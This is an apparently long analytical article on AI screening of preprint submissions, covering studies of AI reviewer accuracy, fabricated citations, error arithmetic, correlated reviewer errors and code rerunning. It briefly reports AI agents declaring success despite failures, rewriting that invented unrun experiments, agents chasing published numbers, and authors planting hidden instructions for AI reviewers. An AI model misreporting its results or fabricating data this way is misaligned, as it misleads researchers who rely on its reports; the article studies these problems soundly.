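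Kim and colleagues found 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviews that human reviewers did not share. Three of these accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms. The models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements, and treated minor issues as serious. All three could cause AI screening to reject good papers, for example by faulting a method that is standard among specialists or missing a control experiment reported in a supplementary file.

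Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between two AI reviewers (21 percent) than between two humans (3 percent). About a quarter of the AI criticisms had not been raised by any human, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel brings in new criticisms, though a second and third would add less.

These results are in some tension with those of King and Worthington, who found that AI reviews made far fewer incorrect claims than human ones. Kim and colleagues used older models and a harder test, comparing them with the best human reviewer of each paper. The papers they studied also came from the natural and health sciences, often with code and supplements, and specialists checked each criticism. Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem, though. On PeerReview Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 reached an F1 score of 50.5 percent and GPT-5.4 reached 41.4 percent. Kim and colleagues conclude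 that AI reviewers should complement human ones, not replace them.

### Errors that human reviewers miss

Human reviewers miss many errors too. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers assessed reports of clinical trials without knowing that researchers had planted methodological errors in them, such as a faulty way of randomly assigning patients to treatments. The reviewers found 27 percent of the errors.

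In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same task to 15 language models. The weakest found more than half of the errors and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 percent, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. The models might have seen the old papers in training, so the team also tested them on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training ended. The best result on these was 99 percent. Reviews took an average of 1.4 to 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

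The gap between 27 and 96 percent exaggerates the difference in ability. Nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. They would have reached the right verdict but scored low for missing the rest. A language model keeps checking after it finds a serious error, as Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out. The models could also apply reporting standards that were not yet in common use in 2008.

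Гоменюк (2026) reported in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, for the Russian science site N + 1, that two AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked each review against a fixed list of the planted errors. Anthropic makes both judges and the winning model, so the marking could have favoured that model. A fixed list leaves less room for favouritism than asking which review is better, but King and Worthington's choice of a judge from another company was safer.

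False alarms matter more when a repository uses AI reviews to decide which papers to accept. In the control cases, which had no planted errors, the models reported flaws 14 to 29 percent of the time. Some of these flaws were probably real, since the models also objected to papers from leading medical journals, most often because the conclusions went further than the results. That is a reasonable comment for an author, but a repository that refused every paper in which a model found a methodological flaw would turn away many papers that leading journals have published.

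Clinical trials also suit this kind of test unusually well, because they follow strict rules that a model can check the report against. Even on trials, models were recently much weaker. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested them against CONSORT, a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial should contain. They were good at recognising properly reported items but unreliable at spotting omissions and methodological flaws. The two studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but a 2025 assessment of AI reviewers may well be out of date.

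A careful reader can find planted errors because they are in the text, but a report of an invented trial may contain no such errors. The same is true of the invented experiments that aiXiv's voters can't detect.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references are much easier to detect, but journals still publish them. In an audit published in The Lancet, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title didn't appear in any of four large databases. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*).

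Papers with fabricated references are still rare, but their share rose quickly, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz's team thinks language models are the likely cause but doesn't rule out others, such as more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers). Some of the flagged references could be real but obscure works that the databases lack, though that would explain the increase only if authors suddenly began citing many more such works in 2024.

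*Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. The affected papers included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier studies and often shape treatment guidelines. Publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6 percent of the flagged papers, and never because of the fabricated references.

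The audit shows that peer review lets some fabricated references through, but not what share human reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they stopped before publication. The fakes tend to fit the paper's topic, name real researchers and use the right format, so a reviewer would have to look up each title to spot them, which few people will do for a list of 60. A program can easily do this for every paper. This is a strong argument for automatic reference checks, but a repository can run them without having AI decide whether to post the paper.

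### Verdicts

Studies that test AI verdicts on papers need an independent measure of which papers are good. Most use the decisions of human reviewers, who often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Kim and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5 percent in 2014 and 50.6 percent in 2021).

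The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected three quarters of the first one's choices. But the decision still clearly depended in large part on which committee a paper got. An AI reviewer with perfect judgement would often disagree with these committees, and each disagreement would lower its score on the usual tests.

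The tests of aiXiv and AiraXiv both compared AI judgements with human decisions. Their results show that AI scores help predict what human reviewers will accept. They don't show whether the AI or the humans were right when they disagreed, so this kind of test can't establish that an AI reviewer is better than people.

Oded Rechavi, a molecular biologist at Tel Aviv University, has compared AI scores for preprints with the rankings of the journals that later published them. His company's tool, QED, rates the originality and validity of preprints without information about who wrote them, and has scored 57,455 preprints from bioRxiv. His team's validation study covered nearly 5,000 preprints, almost 3,000 of which had since appeared in journals. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* reports that preprints with higher scores tended to appear in higher-ranked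 journals, with exceptions in both directions.

This evidence is closer to what a repository would need to know, but it still falls short. It comes from a white paper by the tool's own developers. Journal rank also depends on human reviewers and editors, so the comparison has some of the same noise as the conference tests. The papers that a repository most needs to judge are missing, because bioRxiv had already screened all of these preprints and the comparison with journal rank leaves out those that no journal had published. Rechavi's team also designed the score to find the top one percent of papers, and a score that separates excellent work from good work may not help a repository much in recognising the worst.

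A paper's score can also depend as much on the model reviewing it as on the paper itself. *Research Analysis*, a set of results on a personal website, compares three AI reviewers that scored the same papers on a six-point scale. Their average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, and their scores differed by at least three points on 49 percent of papers. A repository that posted everything scoring 3.5 or more would probably reject most papers if it used the first reviewer and post most of them if it used the third. aiXiv's panel had the same problem. A repository could partly correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each model, but it would first need papers for which it already knew the right decision.

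### Moderation

These studies compare AI with referees, editors and conference committees, who all judge papers in much more depth than arXiv's moderators do, so none of them tests AI on moderation. Moderation should be easier, because even a score that ranks good papers unreliably might separate them quite well from obvious nonsense.

Researchers have tested some parts of vetting. Elazar and Antoniak tested a model that separates review papers from other papers, aiXiv tested its screen for hidden instructions, and the Lancet audit used a reference check that a repository could run on every submission. These checks all address narrow questions with fairly definite answers, but whether a paper contains original and substantive research is a much vaguer question.

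Results from peer review may not show how well AI models would screen preprints. Models that reviewed Nature-family papers tended to exaggerate minor problems, while DeepSeek V3 accepted almost everything on aiXiv. A repository could therefore reject too many papers with one model and accept too many with another, and a study of how useful the models' comments are would not predict either problem.

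A direct test would need papers that moderators had refused as well as ones they had posted. Elazar and Antoniak couldn't get such data from arXiv, so repositories may have to run the test themselves. The test would also need a human baseline. NeurIPS measured how often its committees disagree by putting the same papers through review twice. If two arXiv moderators independently judged the same thousand submissions, arXiv would learn how consistent its decisions are, and how consistent an AI system would have to be to match them.

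## Error rates, resubmission and shared mistakes at repository scale

Until a repository runs such a test, nobody can say how often an AI gate would make mistakes at arXiv's scale. But arithmetic can show how any assumed pair of error rates would affect a month of submissions, and how the result changes when authors resubmit or when several AI reviewers make the same mistake.

### Turning a score into a decision

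An AI reviewer usually gives each paper a score, and the repository posts papers that reach a set threshold and rejects the rest. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so reducing both requires a more accurate score.

Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested a reviewing tool called AIPR on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of which the conference had rejected. AIPR scored each paper out of 100. The table below, calculated from the published results for each score band, shows what would have happened at four thresholds.

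| Refuse papers scoring below | Share of ICLR's rejects refused | Share of ICLR's accepted papers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 35% | 4% |
| 67 | 62% | 12% |
| 70 | 79% | 33% |
| 72 | 90% | 54% |

AIPR would have had to refuse more than half of the papers ICLR accepted in order to refuse nine in ten of those it rejected. The test comes from the tool's developer, and a third of the accepted papers in the sample were talks at the top of the conference programme, which are easier to tell apart from rejected papers. On the other hand, ICLR's decisions are noisy, and most papers it rejects would be acceptable on arXiv, so screening there should refuse fewer acceptable papers for the same share of unacceptable ones caught.

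The best threshold for refusing a paper depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a repository's operators consider refusing a sound paper five times as bad as posting a worthless one. They should refuse a paper only if the chance that it is worthless exceeds five in six, or about 83 percent, because below that point refusing does more expected harm than posting. For a paper that could help someone cause serious harm, posting is the worse error, and the threshold should be far lower. No single threshold suits both kinds of paper, so a repository needs a separate safety check.

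### A month of submissions

Suppose a repository receives 40,000 papers in a month, about what arXiv received in September 2026, and 10 percent are unfit by its own standard. Its AI screening system catches 90 percent of the unfit papers and rejects 5 percent of the fit ones. These percentages are assumptions.

The gate refuses 3,600 of the 4,000 unfit papers and posts the other 400. It posts 34,200 of the 36,000 fit papers and refuses 1,800. About one posted paper in 86 is unfit, so readers would find this repository quite clean. But a third of the 5,400 refusals are mistakes, because fit papers outnumber unfit ones nine to one and even a small error rate among them produces many wrong refusals.

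The next table keeps the gate the same and changes only the share of submissions that are unfit.

| Unfit share of submissions | Unfit papers posted | Fit papers refused | Share of refusals that are wrong | Share of posted papers that are unfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 1,960 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 400 | 1,800 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 1,200 | 1,400 | 11% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 9.5% |

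When unfit papers are rare, most refusals are wrong, so authors have good reason to distrust them. Refusals are nearly always right when half of all submissions are unfit, but far more unfit papers reach readers. A repository like engrXiv, which declined roughly half of its submissions in 2025, is probably closer to the bottom row than the top.

Accuracy figures from a conference can therefore be misleading when applied to a repository. ICLR had rejected 90 percent of the papers in AIPR's lowest score band, and Georgantas calculates that the figure would be 95.7 percent if the sample had matched ICLR's real acceptance rate of 27.4 percent. If only one in ten submissions to a repository were unfit, and the scores separated fit from unfit papers as well as they separated ICLR's accepted and rejected papers, only about half the papers in that band would be unfit.

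The calculation fails if the two error rates change with the share of unfit papers, which they probably would. If the share rises because language models are writing plausible but empty papers, the new unfit papers will be harder to catch than the old ones. The gate might then catch 70 percent of unfit papers rather than 90 percent. At an unfit share of 30 percent, it would post 3,600 unfit papers instead of 1,200.

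Error rates also vary widely between papers, which an average doesn't show. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) used a simple threshold on human reviewers' ratings to predict ICLR's decisions. The threshold was right for about 91 percent of papers overall, but little better than chance for borderline papers with conflicting ratings. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel checked the problems that AI reviewers reported in papers without planted errors. Only 3 percent of leading systems' complaints about general issues were false, but their complaints about mathematics were false 30 percent of the time in astrophysics papers and 67 percent in machine-learning papers. A repository that refused papers over reported mathematical errors could therefore have a reasonable average error rate and still wrongly refuse many theoretical papers.

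A threshold that works for one venue may fail for another. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that was 66 to 69 percent accurate, about the same as human reviewers at a large conference. The reviewer's prompt and threshold needed recalibrating before it could judge workshop papers.

### Trying again

Authors can resubmit refused papers, sometimes after changing very little. If an unfit paper passes with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails all k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it passes at least once is therefore

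1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, an unfit paper has a 10 percent chance of being accepted on the first try, 19 percent within two tries and 41 percent within five. The table shows the results for the 40,000 papers above, assuming that every refused author keeps resubmitting up to the limit.

| Tries allowed | Unfit papers posted | Fit papers still refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 760 | 90 |
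| 3 | 1,084 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,638 | 0 |

Allowing one retry looks well worthwhile, because it rescues 1,710 fit papers while letting in 360 more unfit ones. Further retries rescue almost no fit papers and mostly help unfit ones. They also add work, since with five tries the 4,000 unfit papers would produce about 16,400 submissions.

Not everyone tries again after a rejection. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) models a single challenge to a rejection and gives the chance of acceptance as p + s(1 − p)p, where p is the chance of acceptance on each attempt and s is the probability that the author challenges. If half of the refused unfit papers were resubmitted once, the repository would post 580 unfit papers. People often give up because resubmitting is tedious, but an automated research agent could resubmit with almost no effort, so s may approach 1 as more submissions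 come from agents.

The formula overstates the benefit of retrying if papers differ in their chances of passing. In the extreme case, one unfit paper in ten always passes the gate and the other nine never do. The average p is still 0.1, but after five tries only 10 percent have passed, not the 41 percent the formula gives.

NeurIPS's experiments with two committees suggest that real papers lie somewhere in between. *PaperScorer* (2026) fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the results. The average paper had a 26 percent chance of acceptance, and the committees disagreed on about 23 percent of papers. If every paper had the same 26 percent chance, 78 percent would be accepted within five independent tries. With the fitted spread of chances, only about 53 percent would be, because many of the papers left after several rejections had a low chance from the start.

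Retrying is also less useful when the same model judges the paper each time. The full AIPR system's scores for a given paper had a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, compared with 2.8 points for the same model with a one-paragraph prompt. *APRES* (2026) presents greater consistency than human committees as an advantage of AI review. Consistency does help with unfit papers, since they won't get through by luck. But a sound paper that a consistent gate misjudges will fail each time it is resubmitted. The 1,710 rescued papers in the table depend on the gate changing its verdict.

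Revision can have the opposite effect. If an author uses the gate's comments to make a paper look better, p rises with each try and the formula understates how many unfit papers get in. Repositories that return detailed reviews and allow unlimited attempts are especially vulnerable. Withholding comments would reduce the problem, but honest authors would lose the most useful thing an AI reviewer gives them.

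*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when authors know how good their papers are and can resubmit to a conference until it accepts them. If the conference sets its threshold at the quality it wants, noisy reviews eventually let weaker papers in, so it has to set the threshold higher. The gap grows with the noise in the reviews and the authors' patience. In simulations, keeping past reviews on file reduced the reviewing load without lowering quality, although the saving was sometimes small.

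However, a stricter threshold requires more reviewing. In the simulated research community of *Science Utopia?* (2026), papers went through more attempts when acceptance got harder. Limiting attempts deals with the problem more directly, and arXiv's cap already slows repeated attempts because declined papers count towards it.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A repository can also try to reduce errors by using several AI reviewers instead of one. This works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers would accept one in ten unfit papers, and a paper needs three acceptances, as it does on aiXiv. If the reviewers err independently, fewer than 1 percent of unfit papers get three acceptances, so about 34 of the 4,000 get in. If all five always make the same mistakes, 400 get in, the same as with one reviewer.

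Statisticians measure the cases in between with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is instead

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of a single reviewer's error. Setting this equal to σ² / m, the variance for m independent reviewers, gives the panel's effective size:

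m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five reviewers whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent reviewers. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number of reviewers can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

An error correlation of 0.6 is realistic for several copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.83 between the forecasting errors of agents running the same model, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing models helps somewhat. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the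 nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of five is equivalent to about two independent models.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. A repository therefore could not safely treat a unanimous verdict as certain.

Using models from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors less than one might hope. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from two companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that larger, more accurate ones had highly correlated errors even across providers, so better models may not make better panels. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested models on labelling products for online shops, is more encouraging.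 Its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single member. In Kohli's tests, by contrast, the best single model matched or beat the panel.

The formula for effective size assumes that all reviewers have errors of similar size and that each pair is about equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the formula describes averages of errors rather than majority votes, and the two can give very different results. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes, the five reviewers above would post about 360 of the 4,000 unfit papers at ρ = 0.6, only slightly fewer than the 400 that a single reviewer would post.

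The formula also does not account for a bias that every reviewer shares. If they all score confident prose too highly, averaging their scores will not remove that error, even if their other errors are independent.

Finally, part of the measured correlation may arise because some papers are harder to judge than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two independent judges will both succeed on easy questions and both fail on hard ones, so how much agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline. Kohli tried to allow for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall on the main test. The questions were about short texts, though, and the correlation could be higher or lower for judgements of whole papers.

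### AI reviews at ICLR 2026

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on papers in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. They argue that AI shouldn't write reviews until researchers have shown that it preserves diversity of judgement and that authors can't easily raise their scores without improving the science. They think current systems fail on both counts.

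Baumann and colleagues started with all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. The detector Pangram had labelled 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The researchers turned each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and measured how similar the reviews of different papers were. The average similarity was 0.486 among AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the rest. The difference is fairly small, but it appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas.

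They then had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers under controlled conditions, where the differences were larger.

| What they compared | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Reviews of different papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 |

The AI reviewers asked the same questions about many papers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while no phrase of similar length appeared in as many as 1 percent of the real ICLR reviews sampled. The gap between human and AI reviews of the same paper grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so standard introductions and summaries don't explain the gap.

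Each model used one fixed prompt, which probably made its reviews more alike than they would be in practice. Embeddings capture style as well as substance, so they are an imperfect measure of whether two reviews make the same criticisms.

The scores avoid that problem. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.18 for pairs of human reviewers across the conference. The 0.49 figure should not be used in the formula for effective size, which needs the correlation between errors, because two good reviewers should agree about a good paper even if their errors are unrelated. But the AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human ones, so the models mostly agreed about something other than what the human reviewers valued. With only 60 papers, these figures are rough.

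Human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82 percent of the time, and a higher average AI score 71 percent of the time. This comparison favours people, since the conference's human chairs made the decisions. Combining all the scores raised the figure to 88 percent. But reviewers had submitted the AI reviews as ordinary reviews and the chairs took them into account, so the increase doesn't show that the AI reviews added good judgement.

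### Polish

Baumann and colleagues also had language models rewrite the 60 papers without running any new experiments. They tested 24 combinations of three AI reviewers and several versions of the rewriting procedure, and scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The rewrites mostly changed the wording, adding hedging and emphasis. The researchers also read five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, and found that the rewriting had added invented material to some of them, including results of an experiment that nobody had run.

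An increase of 0.45 matters only for papers near the threshold, but there may be many of these, since more than half of the papers in the AIPR test scored within an eight-point range out of 100. Some authors also deliberately try to influence AI reviewers, and any screening process has to be designed with this in mind. Rewriting is a harder problem because many authors do it only to improve their English, and most conferences allow it.

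Human reviewers also share biases and reward polish. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), which Kuhle (2026) cites in *AI-Augmented Research*, referees read a paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a junior researcher. When only the laureate's name appeared, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent when no name appeared and 65 percent when only the junior researcher's name did. An AI reviewer that never sees the names can't make this mistake.

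Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are spread across many people and partly cancel out, while errors in a widely used model affect every paper in the same direction. This is convincing for individual quirks, such as one reviewer's dislike of a method. It is much less convincing for prestige, because a second referee who is equally impressed by a Nobel Prize won't correct the first. Kohli found human panels roughly twice as independent as the AI panel, but this comparison also misses errors that most people share, because it counted whatever answer most people chose as correct.

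In the rewriting test, Baumann and colleagues also didn't give the rewritten papers to human reviewers, whose scores might have risen too. Clear, careful prose used to be some evidence of careful work because it took effort, and both human and AI reviewers may still reward it now that it takes almost none. The test does show that screening papers with these models would reward rewriting, and that authors could check the effect before submitting by running the same model, which they can't do with the human moderator who will read the paper.

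### Unusual ideas and a dominant repository

The kind of fit papers a gate refuses can matter more than the number. If the 1,800 wrongly refused papers in the example were a random sample, every field would temporarily lose about 5 percent of its fit papers. But suppose that 720 of the 36,000 fit papers are unusual, and the gate refuses 60 percent of those and just under 4 percent of the others. The total would still be 1,800 and the published error rate 5 percent, even though the gate had refused most of the month's unusual fit papers.

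Human review may have the same tendency, and Kuhle cites evidence that it penalises novel research. But how an unusual paper fares with human reviewers depends partly on who reads it. One of arXiv's moderators may dislike an approach that another finds interesting, and each moderator's preferences affect only the papers in one area, whereas a single model's bias would affect all 40,000 papers.

Kuhle's mathematical model shows how this could distort a whole literature. Suppose 100 papers address a yes-or-no question that the AI gets wrong. Twenty of them repeat the AI's answer. The other 80 are careful, independent studies, of which 64 reach the right answer and 16 the wrong one. Someone who reads all 100 sees 64 papers against 36 and draws the right conclusion. If an AI reviewer accepts every paper that agrees with it but only half of those that disagree, the literature contains 32 papers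 with the right answer and 36 with the wrong one, so the majority view is now wrong.

In general, if careful papers are right with probability q and the AI accepts dissenting papers with probability r, the majority stays correct only while the share of papers that copy the AI is below

1 − 1 / (q(1 + r))

With q = 0.8, this limit is 37.5 percent if the AI accepts all dissenting papers, 16.7 percent if it accepts half, and zero if it accepts a quarter. The model assumes that the AI is no more likely to accept a correct dissenting paper than an incorrect one. A reviewer that could follow a good argument against its own view would do better, but Kuhle has no data on how current AI models behave. The model also allows only two answers to a question, and many research questions have more.

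Kuhle's remedy is a preprint server without peer review, where readers can find papers that reviewers rejected. If AI screened submissions to that server, it could reject the same papers, particularly if it used the same models as the journals.

The harm from wrongly refusing a paper depends on the author's alternatives, and other repositories help only if their vetting methods differ. Suppose a sound but unusual paper has an even chance of refusal at each of five repositories. If they judge independently, all five refuse it about 3 percent of the time. If they all use the same model and it reaches the same verdict each time, all five refuse it 50 percent of the time, just as if there were only one repository.

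Worthless papers would also get five chances at those five independent repositories, which gives each one the 41 percent overall chance of being posted calculated earlier. This seems worth accepting, because a worthless paper on a minor repository wastes a little time for the few people who open it, while a good idea that no repository will post may not reach anyone who could use it.

A refusal from a dominant repository such as arXiv does more harm than one from a smaller repository, even when the author can post the paper elsewhere. Researchers in many fields look for new work on arXiv and may never see a paper it refused. Authors who know this will write what they expect the repository to accept. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, rewriting raised the average similarity between papers from 0.497 to 0.529. That was the effect of one rewrite on 60 papers, and it concerned style more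 than ideas, but a dominant repository would apply the same pressure to a whole field for years.

Centralisation has one real advantage. If a model systematically refuses good papers of a certain kind, its operators can correct the fault for everyone at once, which is far easier than changing the habits of 300 volunteers. But readers never see the refused papers that would reveal the fault, so the operators need another way to find it, such as having people check a sample of refusals.

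Narrow checks, such as those for plagiarism or invented references, are unlikely to exclude unusual ideas. Judgements of originality and substance are riskier, because a model can easily mistake unfamiliar work for bad work. A dominant repository could let software reject only papers that fail the narrow checks and post the rest with AI scores, much as AiraXiv does, but it would then have to accept more worthless papers.

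## Checking code, data and proofs instead of the text

Software can run some narrow checks on a paper's numbers, code, data or proofs without relying on its prose. These checks matter because a reviewer who has only the text can't tell a real experiment from a well-described invented one.

Suppose two papers each report a trial of a memory exercise on 60 volunteers. One team ran the trial, while the other had a language model write up a trial that never took place. Both papers contain a sensible method, a table of plausible results and a cautious discussion. If invented papers read as well as real ones, reading them doesn't help tell them apart. If 5 percent of submissions are invented, a paper that reads well still has a 5 percent chance of being invented.

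Checking something other than the text can lower the chance that a passing paper is invented. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers are invented, and that every real study passes the check but only one in five invented ones does. Then 950 real papers and 10 invented ones would pass, and the chance would fall to about 1 percent.

An honest author can still report false results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six AI agents that worked on four research ideas using 2025 models. Three ideas failed, and one recurring problem was that the agents declared success despite obvious failures. Newer models may do this less often, but a reviewer who saw only the final report would have trouble noticing when it happens.

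The table ranks kinds of research by how much a machine can check directly, starting with the most.

| Kind of research | What a machine can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a formal proof | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Computational experiments | Whether the code gives the reported results | Whether the experiment tests the paper's claim |
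| Analysis of existing data | Whether the analysis gives the reported results | Whether the data are genuine |
| Laboratory, clinical and field studies | Whether the reported numbers are consistent | Whether anyone did the work |

One paper can belong in two rows, as a drug trial does if its authors share their data.

### Arithmetic

The easiest checks use only the numbers in the paper. Suppose 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The 25 answers must add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of 25 answers has a mean of 3.47. Researchers call this check the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

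With 25 answers, a mean can have only 25 of the 100 two-digit decimal endings. Someone who makes up a mean without doing the arithmetic therefore has about a three in four chance of choosing an impossible one, and three made-up means would all pass less than 2 percent of the time. The test gets weaker as the sample grows. With 50 answers, half of all two-decimal means are possible, and with 100 or more they all are.

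Software can also recalculate a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. A t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.036, so a paper that reports those figures with a p-value of 0.01 is inconsistent. The free program statcheck searches the text of psychology papers for such mismatches.

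An impossible mean can come from missing answers or a typing error rather than fabrication. If six of the 25 people skipped the question, the mean comes from 19 answers, and 66 divided by 19 rounds to 3.47. A repository would do better to ask about a failed test than to refuse the paper automatically.

These tests mostly catch careless fabrication. A language model that can write code can generate 25 fake answers and calculate their mean, and the result will pass.

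### Rerunning code

If authors supply their code and data, software can repeat the analysis and compare the output with the paper. This is a much stronger check than AutoXiv's requirement of a link to public code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, explains that an agent that only wrote plausible code can leave the same files as one that reproduced a result. To tell them apart, an outsider needs evidence from the run. Among the systems in the survey, 83 percent release code, but only 38 percent release execution traces and random seeds. Execution traces are logs of what the program did, and random seeds are the starting values that make its random choices repeatable.

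Code also often fails on another computer because a file is missing or a software version has changed. *Agentic Publication Protocol* (Lu and Qi, 2026) proposes a standard package to prevent this. It contains the paper, code, data, details of the computing environment and a file of instructions for an AI agent, so that the agent can reproduce key results where possible.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) made rerunning each study part of the research process. An agent chose a question, ran a study on a laptop and wrote a paper. A reviewer model from a different family then reran the study from its records before the agent revised the paper. All five runs produced a paper whose results others can recompute. But the same system had kept the records so that the studies could be rerun, and a repository would receive much messier files from strangers.

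*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tests Claude Code and Codex on material from published studies. Its benchmark includes only tasks whose code gave identical results when people ran it three times. This is a fair test of the agents, but it leaves out the faulty code a repository would also have to handle.

The study also examines what happens when an agent is prompted to put matching the published result ahead of running the supplied code faithfully. Such an agent might try one analysis after another until it got the published number. A repository could guard against this by withholding the paper's results from the agent and using a simple program to compare the numbers afterwards.

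Rerunning everything can cost as much as the original computation, which is a serious problem for a paper about training a large model. Spot checks are cheaper. Suppose a paper reports 20 separate results, the authors made up four of them, and the repository reruns k results at random. The chance of hitting at least one invented result is

1 − C(16, k) / C(20, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Rerunning three results would catch the authors 51 percent of the time, and rerunning five would catch them 72 percent of the time.

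A successful rerun shows only that the code produces the reported numbers. If researchers accidentally test a model on examples from its training data, the code will give the same inflated accuracy every time. If a language model made up the data, the analysis will still reproduce every figure.

### The alphaXiv trial

The most direct evidence on what rerunning adds comes from a trial on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints. From August 19 to November 12, 2026, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, mostly on subjects such as how language models work and how to train them further. According to Times Higher Education, people chose broad themes, and 936 agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Each agent typically led one study from the literature review to publication.

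The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms, where they criticised one another's plans and often retracted their own mistaken claims before publication. But the organisers' report, which has not been peer reviewed, concludes that this was not enough to ensure rigour. When evaluation relied on the manuscript alone, agents often overstated null findings and "overlooked errors in experimental code".

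In the final week, one laboratory started the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers assessed the text, read the attached code and reran experiments on the original data. They found flaws that text-only AI review had missed. An AI-only repository could do the same for computational papers, but a journal that ran for about a week can't show how well this would work at arXiv's volume.

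Soha, a Vietnamese news site, reports that checks in the trial overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. In these cases, someone tested important criticisms from reviews by rerunning code and consulting the data, so they are not a random sample of the 936 studies. It is also unclear from the wording whether the checks overturned the studies' conclusions or the reviewers'. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* doesn't settle this, because it carries the same news agency text, which credits the Israeli science site Hayadan.

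If the studies were wrong, and each case concerned a different study, at least 8 percent of the 936 studies had a wrong main conclusion. If the reviewers were wrong, the figure gives no error rate for the studies, but about half of the tested criticisms would have misled a repository that relied on them. Either way, execution changed the answer in about half of the disputed cases.

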